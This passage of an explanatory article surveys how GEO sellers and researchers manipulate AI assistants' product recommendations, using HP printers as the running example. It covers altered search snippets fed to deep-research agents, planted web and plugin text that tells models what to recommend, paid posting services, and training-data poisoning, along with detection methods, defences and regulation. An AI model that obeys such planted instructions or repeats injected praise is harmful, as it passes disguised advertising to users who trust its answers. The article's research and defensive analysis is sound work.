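The table correctly shows where the text goes, but its description of training poisoning fits backdoors better than belief manipulation. A company that planted praise for HP in training data would also have a commercial motive, need no trigger, and be able to use the same fake reviews.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov altered far less text. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report from the results. These agents kept finding the same Reddit threads and other public pages for different questions on a topic. The researchers chose the page that came up most often and added about 13 words to the snippet the search engine returned with it. They did this by intercepting the search results of three open agents, so no real page changed.

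The altered snippet came back in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented product or business. The chance that any one report would mention it was therefore lower. For the agent called Co-STORM:

60.6% of runs returned the snippet × 50.6% of those reports mentioned the invention ≈ 31% of all reports

The subject mattered too. When the search returned the snippet, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 67% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false text on real sites, but they did check which sources those agents cite. Public platforms such as Reddit and YouTube supplied 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% in OpenAI's version, so a planted Reddit comment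 would probably influence Gemini's far more.

### Results on the live web

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one test page on each of 56 subjects that reliable sources had barely covered, then waited for real assistants to find the pages. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro used, cited or listed the page in 31% of tests, or 42% excluding new sites that the researchers hadn't submitted to search engines. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a page included a warning.

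But Guerra and colleagues' questions already contained the obscure term or framing that the page was about. A customer who just asks which printer to buy gives the search engine no terms that point to an unknown company's page.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested a more commercial kind of question. They posted articles on sites that AI search tools often cite, then questioned ten of those tools for a week. Eight of the ten cited an article about an invented concept. Once a tool had begun citing the articles, the results were:

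| Subject of the articles | Answers citing an article | Answers containing its distinctive claims |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing topic | 19% | 4% |

Only three of the ten tools cited the product articles, and those that did often linked to the page without repeating what made the product sound good, so an agency that counts citations would overestimate its success with a product.

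Results also depended heavily on where the article was posted. In matched comparisons, a single article on a frequently cited site always appeared in answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations in a week even with 40. Germain's personal website worked within a day, so using one's own site can work, but not reliably.

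Once an assistant has found a page, the wording can greatly affect where the assistant ranks it. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, with the same specifications and almost the same price. They gave the pages' addresses to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. Pages rewritten with the best method came first 66% to 76% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

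That method had the advantage of feedback from ChatGPT's rankings while the researchers were developing the text. When Kong and colleagues gave the text directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model ranked those pages last, with an average position of 5.6 out of 6. A company therefore can't assume that a page written to rank well with ChatGPT will rank well with every model.

### When every seller does it

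*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) shows that carefully written web pages led Bing and Perplexity to promote the attacker's products and discredit competitors. Similar text in the documentation for plugins, which add functions to a chatbot, worked on GPT-4 and Claude. The paper also shows that this can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the model whatever the others do, but the answers get worse for everyone when all sellers do it.

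Those pages addressed the model directly and told it what to recommend, and a developer can look for such instructions. Chu and Hou found the same dilemma with ordinary sales copy, which they put in the prompt rather than on live pages. On their measure of a brand's gain, the benefit of claiming scientific backing fell from 0.802 to 0.007 when all nine invented brands made similar claims. A brand that made no such claims while its competitors did got no recommendations.

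The well-known brand won, regaining most of its recommendations without changing its own description. If small printer companies all exaggerated equally, HP might have the advantage because of what the model had learned about it. But none of the small companies could safely stop exaggerating. The founder of a Chinese GEO company told the state broadcaster that its clients "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning", while doing it themselves.

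### What GEO sellers offer

GEO is already an ordinary commercial service. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 sellers, whose advertised entry prices ran from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-speaking market and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China. The China Media Project cites three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One Chinese seller claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

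The sellers in the survey mostly offered to monitor what assistants said about a client and to write or rewrite content. Some also posted it on other sites or adapted it to particular assistants. None of the service categories involved training data. One Chinese seller advertised placing content on "model-weight platforms", which probably means sites that heavily influence assistants' answers, not a way to change a model's weights.

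Liu and colleagues also bought the cheapest service from one seller, for $14. Within half an hour of payment, the seller had published 13 posts about a research topic the researchers had invented. An hour later, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, had said after the Apollo-9 broadcast that such systems didn't affect the chatbot. This was a single purchase, and because the topic was invented, no other pages competed with the posts.

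Some of the trade's selling points are weaker than they look. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that a frequently quoted gain of "up to 40%" in visibility comes from a simulator in which the model had already received five documents. It isn't evidence that a page will rise in ChatGPT's answers. Adding a block of frequently asked questions is also common advice. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) examined 90 days of answers about home internet service and found that pages with such a block received 18% more citations. But the advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, because popular sites use these blocks more often.

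### The two routes side by side

| | What the model looks up | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | As little as $14 for an invented topic; far more where pages compete | Unknown; rough estimates run from 6,300 to 76 million posted comments |
| Delay | An hour to several days | At least several months |
| Feedback | The same day | Once per model release, mixed with other changes |
| Persistence | As long as searches keep finding the page | A year or more, if the preference survives post-training |
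| Visible source | Often a link | None |
| Removal | Delete the page or drop it from search | Train the model further, or retrain it |

Changing what a model has learned is attractive mainly because the effects last longer than those of changing what it looks up, which fade quickly. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in successive two-week periods. After two weeks, 40% of the variation between pages was still the same, and after ten weeks only 14% was. An agency that got HP's page into ChatGPT's answers in July might have to repeat the work by September.

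Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove it from answers. Liu and colleagues took down all their articles after 11 days, and some assistants were still citing them when the experiment ended four days later. They suspect cached copies were the reason. Removing a claim this way is still much faster than waiting for a new model. A link in an answer shows where a claim was published, but not who paid for it.

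### Is changing what a model has learned worth the trouble?

Gwern, who writes partly for future training sets, has suggested that pretraining may be an inefficient way to influence a model. A manipulator has to publish a lot of text and hope that a developer collects it and the model retains it. With retrieval, one page that ranks well in search may be enough. For a company launching a printer next month, that seems reason enough to target retrieval instead of pretraining.

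Retrieval can also override a learned preference. In Chu and Hou's experiments, models still chose the well-known brand in only 2% to 5% of trials when an invented competitor had clearly better specifications. A company could spend years teaching models to favour HP and still lose the recommendation when a model retrieves a page with claims of better test results for a competitor.

But retrieval can't help when the assistant doesn't search, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did in Parikh's spot check of short shopping questions. Even when an assistant does search, its learned preferences affect what it looks for. Chen and Koudas asked GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind their ChatGPT data, which brands it would recommend for each question without searching. When it already favoured a brand, it included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Among equally ranked pages,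 its odds of citing a page were also 1.6 times as high if the page came from a website it would have named without searching.

In 46% of cases where the same model mentioned a brand that the user hadn't, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Some of those names may still have come from retrieval, because the model typically consulted 26 pages and cited only three. The figures about searches are also correlations. Famous brands have more pages written about them, which could make a model more likely both to know them and to find them.

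A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the name itself matters. Chen and Koudas gave the model descriptions of five products at a time and attached brand names at random, telling it that the names carried no information. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Being well known wasn't always an advantage. In a related test, revealing the real names lowered the result for Spectrum, a large cable company, by 33 percentage points and raised Google Fiber's by 12, probably because many of the questions were about fiber. For a manipulator, then, what the model has learned about HP matters as well as whether it knows the name.

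Learned knowledge also seems to make models harder to fool with fake pages. The models Luo and Chen tested accepted the invented brand in 82% of cases for restaurants, but only 23% for phones and computers. They generally accepted it less often in categories where they agreed more on which real brands to recommend when given no pages (correlation -0.65). This doesn't prove that knowledge of the brands caused the resistance. More capable models weren't necessarily safer either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

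This looks inconsistent with Chu and Hou's finding that a small advantage in specifications could outweigh a famous brand. The difference may be that Chu and Hou gave the models neat lists with comparable ratings and prices, while real web pages leave out details and mix opinions with claims that are hard to compare. A learned preference probably matters most when the pages don't clearly favour one product, which must be common with printers.

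The better route also depends on how much models have already learned about the company. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with small vendors of business software, which GPT-5.4 nano named for only 2% to 16% of questions without searching. When a cited third-party page mentioned one of these vendors, the odds of the vendor appearing in the answer rose about 40-fold, compared with about fourfold in the home internet market. An unknown printer company would therefore gain most from independent reviews that assistants can find today. HP already benefits from what models have learned, so it might have more reason to care about which associations the next model learns.

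A company could also try both at once, since a page written for search may later become training data. Chen and Koudas hypothesize that an effective strategy would combine accurate associations in the model with pages that the model's resulting searches can find. Nobody has yet tested this, which would require changing what a model has learned about a brand and then observing what it searches for.

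## Could the manipulation be detected or prevented?

Developers could make it harder to plant a brand preference, but nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to recognize one in a finished model. A model that recommends HP because of planted comments gives the same answer as one that learned from the comments of satisfied customers. Regulators have an easier task, because they can punish people for fake reviews without proving that any model learned from them.

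### Noticing a shift and explaining it

A shift between two versions of a model is easy to measure. Suppose 40% of the old version's printer answers name HP, and the true figure for the new version is 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs this many answers from each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

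Anyone with an account could collect 1,530 answers, but the auditor would have to vary the questions because a single wording may skew the answers. The old version must also still be available, so tests of recent models usually have to be done within a year or so.

Finding out why the shift happened is much harder. The developer may have changed the post-training, or HP may have released better printers. Comparing HP with similar brands would help a little, because new post-training that favours good value should raise Brother's share too. It would be more suspicious if HP gained mainly on questions about ink and somebody had been posting thousands of comments about HP's ink use, though a real improvement in ink use would produce the same pattern. A developer who checked 10,000 brands this way would also get about 500 false alarms by chance.

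Completion tests, which revealed Chinese state media's phrases in commercial models, can show that a particular text was in the training data. But the auditor needs a copy of the suspected text, and models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data. An agency that worded every comment differently would leave little for a model to reproduce. Comparing a model's answers across languages, the other method from that research, would work only if the campaign left some languages out.

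Researchers can investigate an open model more thoroughly because they can search its training data. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the data that match a model's answer word for word. This helps trace a copied slogan, but it is much less useful for tracing a preference the model learned from many different sentences. Researchers could still collect every passage comparing HP with Epson and look for clusters that appeared on unrelated sites in the same month.

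The developer of a closed model can do this too, and can also train the clean copy that outsiders lack, at least on a small scale. Graf and colleagues pretrained a 1.3B-parameter model in about nine hours on four servers. A developer who suspected a set of pages could train two models of that size, one with the pages and one without, and compare their preferences. Both would also need post-training, since supervised fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference in the study's larger models. Even then, the result might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

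### Harmless markers

A developer could also measure exposure before anyone attacks, by planting harmless text and looking for it later. Godey and colleagues took a step in this direction with 130 entries about made-up facts, but they put the entries directly into their own training data. To test the whole route, a developer would start on the web, posting invented sentences in the comment sections of sites whose owners had agreed.

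If a developer planted 500 such comments and found 20 in the finished dataset, the survival rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 6.1%. That is precise enough to compare two versions of a filter that differ a lot. The developer could also see which kinds of site the surviving comments came from, all without training a model.

Outsiders can't search a closed dataset, but they could test the model. They would write 1,000 similar sentences about an invented object, choose one at random to publish on a website, and keep the other 999 private. A later model that hadn't trained on the published sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability, so that result would suggest the sentence was in the training data. The test only works if the developer lets users see the probabilities of text they supply, and many don't. A model may also retain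 no trace of a sentence that appeared only once in its training data, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that the sentence was excluded. A positive result would show only that text from that site reaches training, not that it can change what the model recommends.

### What can a filter catch?

Quality filters are designed to catch bad writing, so they would miss a well-written claim such as "HP's printers use less ink than Epson's." A fact-checker would struggle with it too, because it may be true, depending on the model of printer and what people print. Having a language model rewrite the page doesn't help much, because about two thirds of such claims survive.

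A developer could instead train a classifier to recognize paid praise. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 printer reviews are planted, and that the classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would remove 90 planted reviews and 4,995 honest ones, so 98% of the removed reviews would be honest. A developer might accept this, because the model would still have 95% of the honest reviews and only a tenth of the planted ones. Errors that fall unevenly would be a bigger problem. If the classifier mostly flagged enthusiastic reviews of small brands, it would bias the model towards large brands such as HP, even if no agency had planted reviews for them.

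Graf and colleagues propose three defences aimed at comments, none of which they tested:

| Defence | How it would work | What it would miss or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment of comments | Strip comments from the page, or filter them more strictly than the article | Misses an agency's own websites; loses customers' complaints along with planted praise |
| Weighting by source | Flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or count them for less | Penalizes a good article for having an open comment section |
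| Comparing snapshots | Treat comments that appeared between two crawls as riskier | Can't assess a page crawled for the first time; flags honest late comments |

The simplest defense is to strip comments from the training data, which would affect only the 3.4% of crawled pages that have them. For printers, however, this might make the remaining text worse by leaving a larger share of marketing, because customers complain about the price of ink mostly in comments and forums, while manufacturers and paid reviewers publish whole pages.

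Comparing snapshots of the same page is often practical, because Common Crawl had already visited between two thirds and three quarters of the addresses in its recent archives. Deciding how to handle a new comment is harder, because treating it as risky would delay honest reviews of a new printer as well as planted ones.

Site owners could also stop manipulative comments before crawlers see them, by requiring an account, limiting how fast people can post or moderating repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' data. Their private test copies of WordPress, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments, accepted automated posts without a login. Stricter WordPress defaults would protect new sites quickly, but existing sites would presumably keep their current settings.

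Removing near-duplicates is the only defence against mass posting that developers already use widely, and how well it works depends on how the software identifies duplicates. For *TildeOpen LLM*, a model for 34 European languages, developers used software that splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences. If more than half of a paragraph's sequences have already appeared elsewhere, the software marks it as a duplicate. A 38-word comment has 34 such sequences, so this method would remove a copy with a few words changed but keep a comment that made the same point in different words.

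They ran this across the full data for most languages, but only within each source for French and German. English had too much text to run it on, so they relied on whatever the datasets' original makers had done. The defence was therefore weakest in English, the language in which a company like HP would probably most want to advertise.

### Cutting out a known network

TildeOpen's developers are also among the few who have described filtering out propaganda, and their account shows how blunt the available tools are. They first looked at the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed documents from blacklisted ones. The blacklists included sites linked to propaganda, many of which national regulators such as Latvia's media council have banned.

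They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. So they sorted that text into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they tend to share, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The second step filtered texts by subject rather than by the claims they made. It would have removed a Russian historian's careful article about the war as well as a Kremlin press release, along with personal writing by gay Russians. The developers evidently considered this acceptable for a model that mainly needs to handle languages well. Their five benchmarks for the base model measure grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, not whether the filtering changed what the model says about Ukraine.

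The same approach would be useless for printers, because deleting every cluster about them would remove all other information about printers along with the planted praise. Blacklisting an agency's domains would work better, if the developer knew which they were. State media publish under their own names and governments keep lists of them, but an agency can register new domains whenever it likes.

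### What developers say they do

Developers say little about protecting training data from planted text, and most of what they do say concerns search. The clearest exception is a July 2026 statement by China's internet regulator, published in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regulator credits DeepSeek with building anomaly detection into the collection and preparation of its data, to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating its models, but gives no results. Anomaly detection should be good at finding a strange trigger string or a burst of gibberish, but it is probably worse at finding planted praise for a well-known brand, because such praise is common on the web.

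Caixin Global reported in August 2026 that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao had several layers of filtering and that Alibaba's Qwen had an experimental fact-checking feature. It also attributed to Anthropic the view that the most durable solution is to train models to judge for themselves how trustworthy a source is. A model can do that when it retrieves a page and is shown where the page came from, but in pretraining it often gets only the text. A developer could add each page's web address to the training text, which would give the model a chance to learn that some sites are more reliable than others.

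Ordinary post-training is the best-supported defence against learned preferences, although it wasn't designed as one. Developers can't rely on it, because the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived it. Filtering post-training data for mentions of the target is also unreliable, as Draganov and colleagues showed in an experiment with Reagan as the target.

### China after the broadcast

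In March 2026, when the state broadcaster fooled two AI models with its Apollo-9 wristband, Cheng reported that China had no specific rules on GEO. Officials and experts called for some, and one suggestion was an official "white list" of trusted sources. The list would make manipulation harder, but it would also give whoever kept it great influence over what models learn.

The internet regulator acted first. On April 30 it began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI, whose first phase covered data poisoning and unsafe training data practices, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) adds that officials would examine the security of training datasets. By July the regulator had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other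 AI products and removed over six million items of content. Those totals also cover unregistered models and missing AI labels, and the regulator didn't say how many cases involved poisoning. The most relevant figure is the nine open datasets taken offline.

*给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, reports that market regulators have fined at least two GEO companies. A company in Shenzhen probed models to learn what they tended to cite, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. One in Beijing made up figures about itself, including a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Each paid 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. One client could cover that fine in three months, since Caixin Global gives the same sum as the typical quarterly price for shaping what chatbots tell investors about a listed company's earnings.

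The Shenzhen regulator applied the ordinary ban on false advertising. The company broke the law by inventing the ratings, and would presumably have broken it even if no model had ever read them. This makes the existing law easier to use against training data manipulation, because the regulator doesn't have to wait a year for a new model or prove what it learned.

*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a June investigation by the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报, found that the business had never stopped and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Sellers who used to offer to make models recommend a product now offered "source management" and more accurate brand recognition. By October the industry also had voluntary standards, which *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes as covering visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation. These standards may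 help honest clients choose a seller, but they are unlikely to deter sellers who invent ratings.

### Fake reviews in the United States and Europe

US and EU law also prohibit much of the text a manipulator might plant. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. EU consumer law also bans fake reviews and paid articles that don't disclose the payment. An agency that posted thousands of comments from invented HP customers would risk far higher penalties in the United States than the two Chinese companies paid.

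These rules assume that the text misleads consumers. An agency might argue that its pages were written for crawlers and had almost no human readers, so they misled nobody directly. A court would then have to decide whether the rules cover misleading people through a model. They probably should, since the model's users are the people the agency wants to reach, but proving that the text reached them would involve the same problems as detecting the manipulation.

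The FTC has also proposed a policy on AI answers, aimed at developers. Under the proposal, a company that distorts its system's outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological goal may be deceiving its customers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) that AI companies advertise their products as giving the best answer they can, so secretly steering a model away from a correct answer breaks that promise. A developer that HP secretly paid to make its model favor HP would be open to a similar charge, though the motive would be commercial. This reasoning doesn't cover a developer whose model picked up the preference from planted comments, because the developer didn't steer the model.

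The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been wary of blaming toolmakers for what others do with their products. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson opposed the commission's 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. By the same logic, a developer would hardly be responsible for text that strangers planted in its training data. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning as a threat, but its specific requirement to guard against it covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and not shopping advice.

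Search companies can act faster than courts. Google has banned pages mass-produced to manipulate its rankings since 2024, and because AI Overviews summarize search results, a page that Google removes as spam also loses its main route into them. When DeepSeek opened its search service to other companies in October 2026, it said the service would filter out GEO manipulation, according to 寻空 (2026). *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* cautions that the filter may not recognize every manipulation. It is also unclear whether any of these companies removes the pages it has marked as search spam from its training data. Doing so would take little extra work, because the company has already identified the pages.

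### Where does honest publicity end?

The most careful attempt to distinguish optimization from poisoning is *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, by 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition lawyers at Nankai University. They consider it legal to publish true, checkable information, even repeatedly, so that AI systems will recommend a product. They say regulators should ask whether the content is true, whether the company spread it by fair means, whether people can recognize it as advertising, and whether it misleads them.

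That standard permits Gwern's signed essays and rules out invented customers, but the cases in between are harder. 陈 and 朱 describe a company that posts many items, none of them clearly false, which together give a one-sided picture. They think such a campaign may be unlawful, depending on the evidence. For example, HP could publish 500 true articles about its cheapest ink and none about its most expensive. Manufacturers have always been selective in a similar way in their brochures, but readers know that the manufacturer wrote them.

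Training a language model on advertisements makes the requirement that advertising be recognizable very hard to meet. Suppose a magazine runs an article paid for by HP and clearly labels it as an advertisement. Text extraction may remove the label as clutter, and even if it doesn't, the model can learn to associate HP with reliability without mentioning that HP paid for the article. The user then gets undisclosed advertising, even though nobody broke the law by failing to disclose it.

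If somebody broke the law, the two lawyers would divide responsibility according to what each party knew and controlled. A client who ordered fake ratings, or knew about them and let them continue, would normally bear the main responsibility. The GEO company would also be liable if it invented the ratings or knowingly helped. The AI company wouldn't be fully liable just for repeating a false claim, but it couldn't avoid responsibility by calling its technology neutral, and it would have to meet its legal duties for the training data it controls.

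They also distinguish two accusations that need different evidence. A regulator can accuse a company of false advertising without showing that any AI system repeated the claim. But to accuse it of disrupting an AI service, the regulator would have to prove technical interference and its effects, and a single bad answer wouldn't be enough. On this view, the Beijing regulator went rather far in saying that the invented figures had disrupted AI search products.

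To make such cases provable, 陈 and 朱 want clients and agencies to keep records of what they published, where and when. A few weeks of records might be enough for search, but records would have to be kept for several years to be useful for training. A regulator can also order an agency to delete its pages and ask other sites to remove their copies, but that wouldn't remove the pages from archived crawls or change the models already trained on them.
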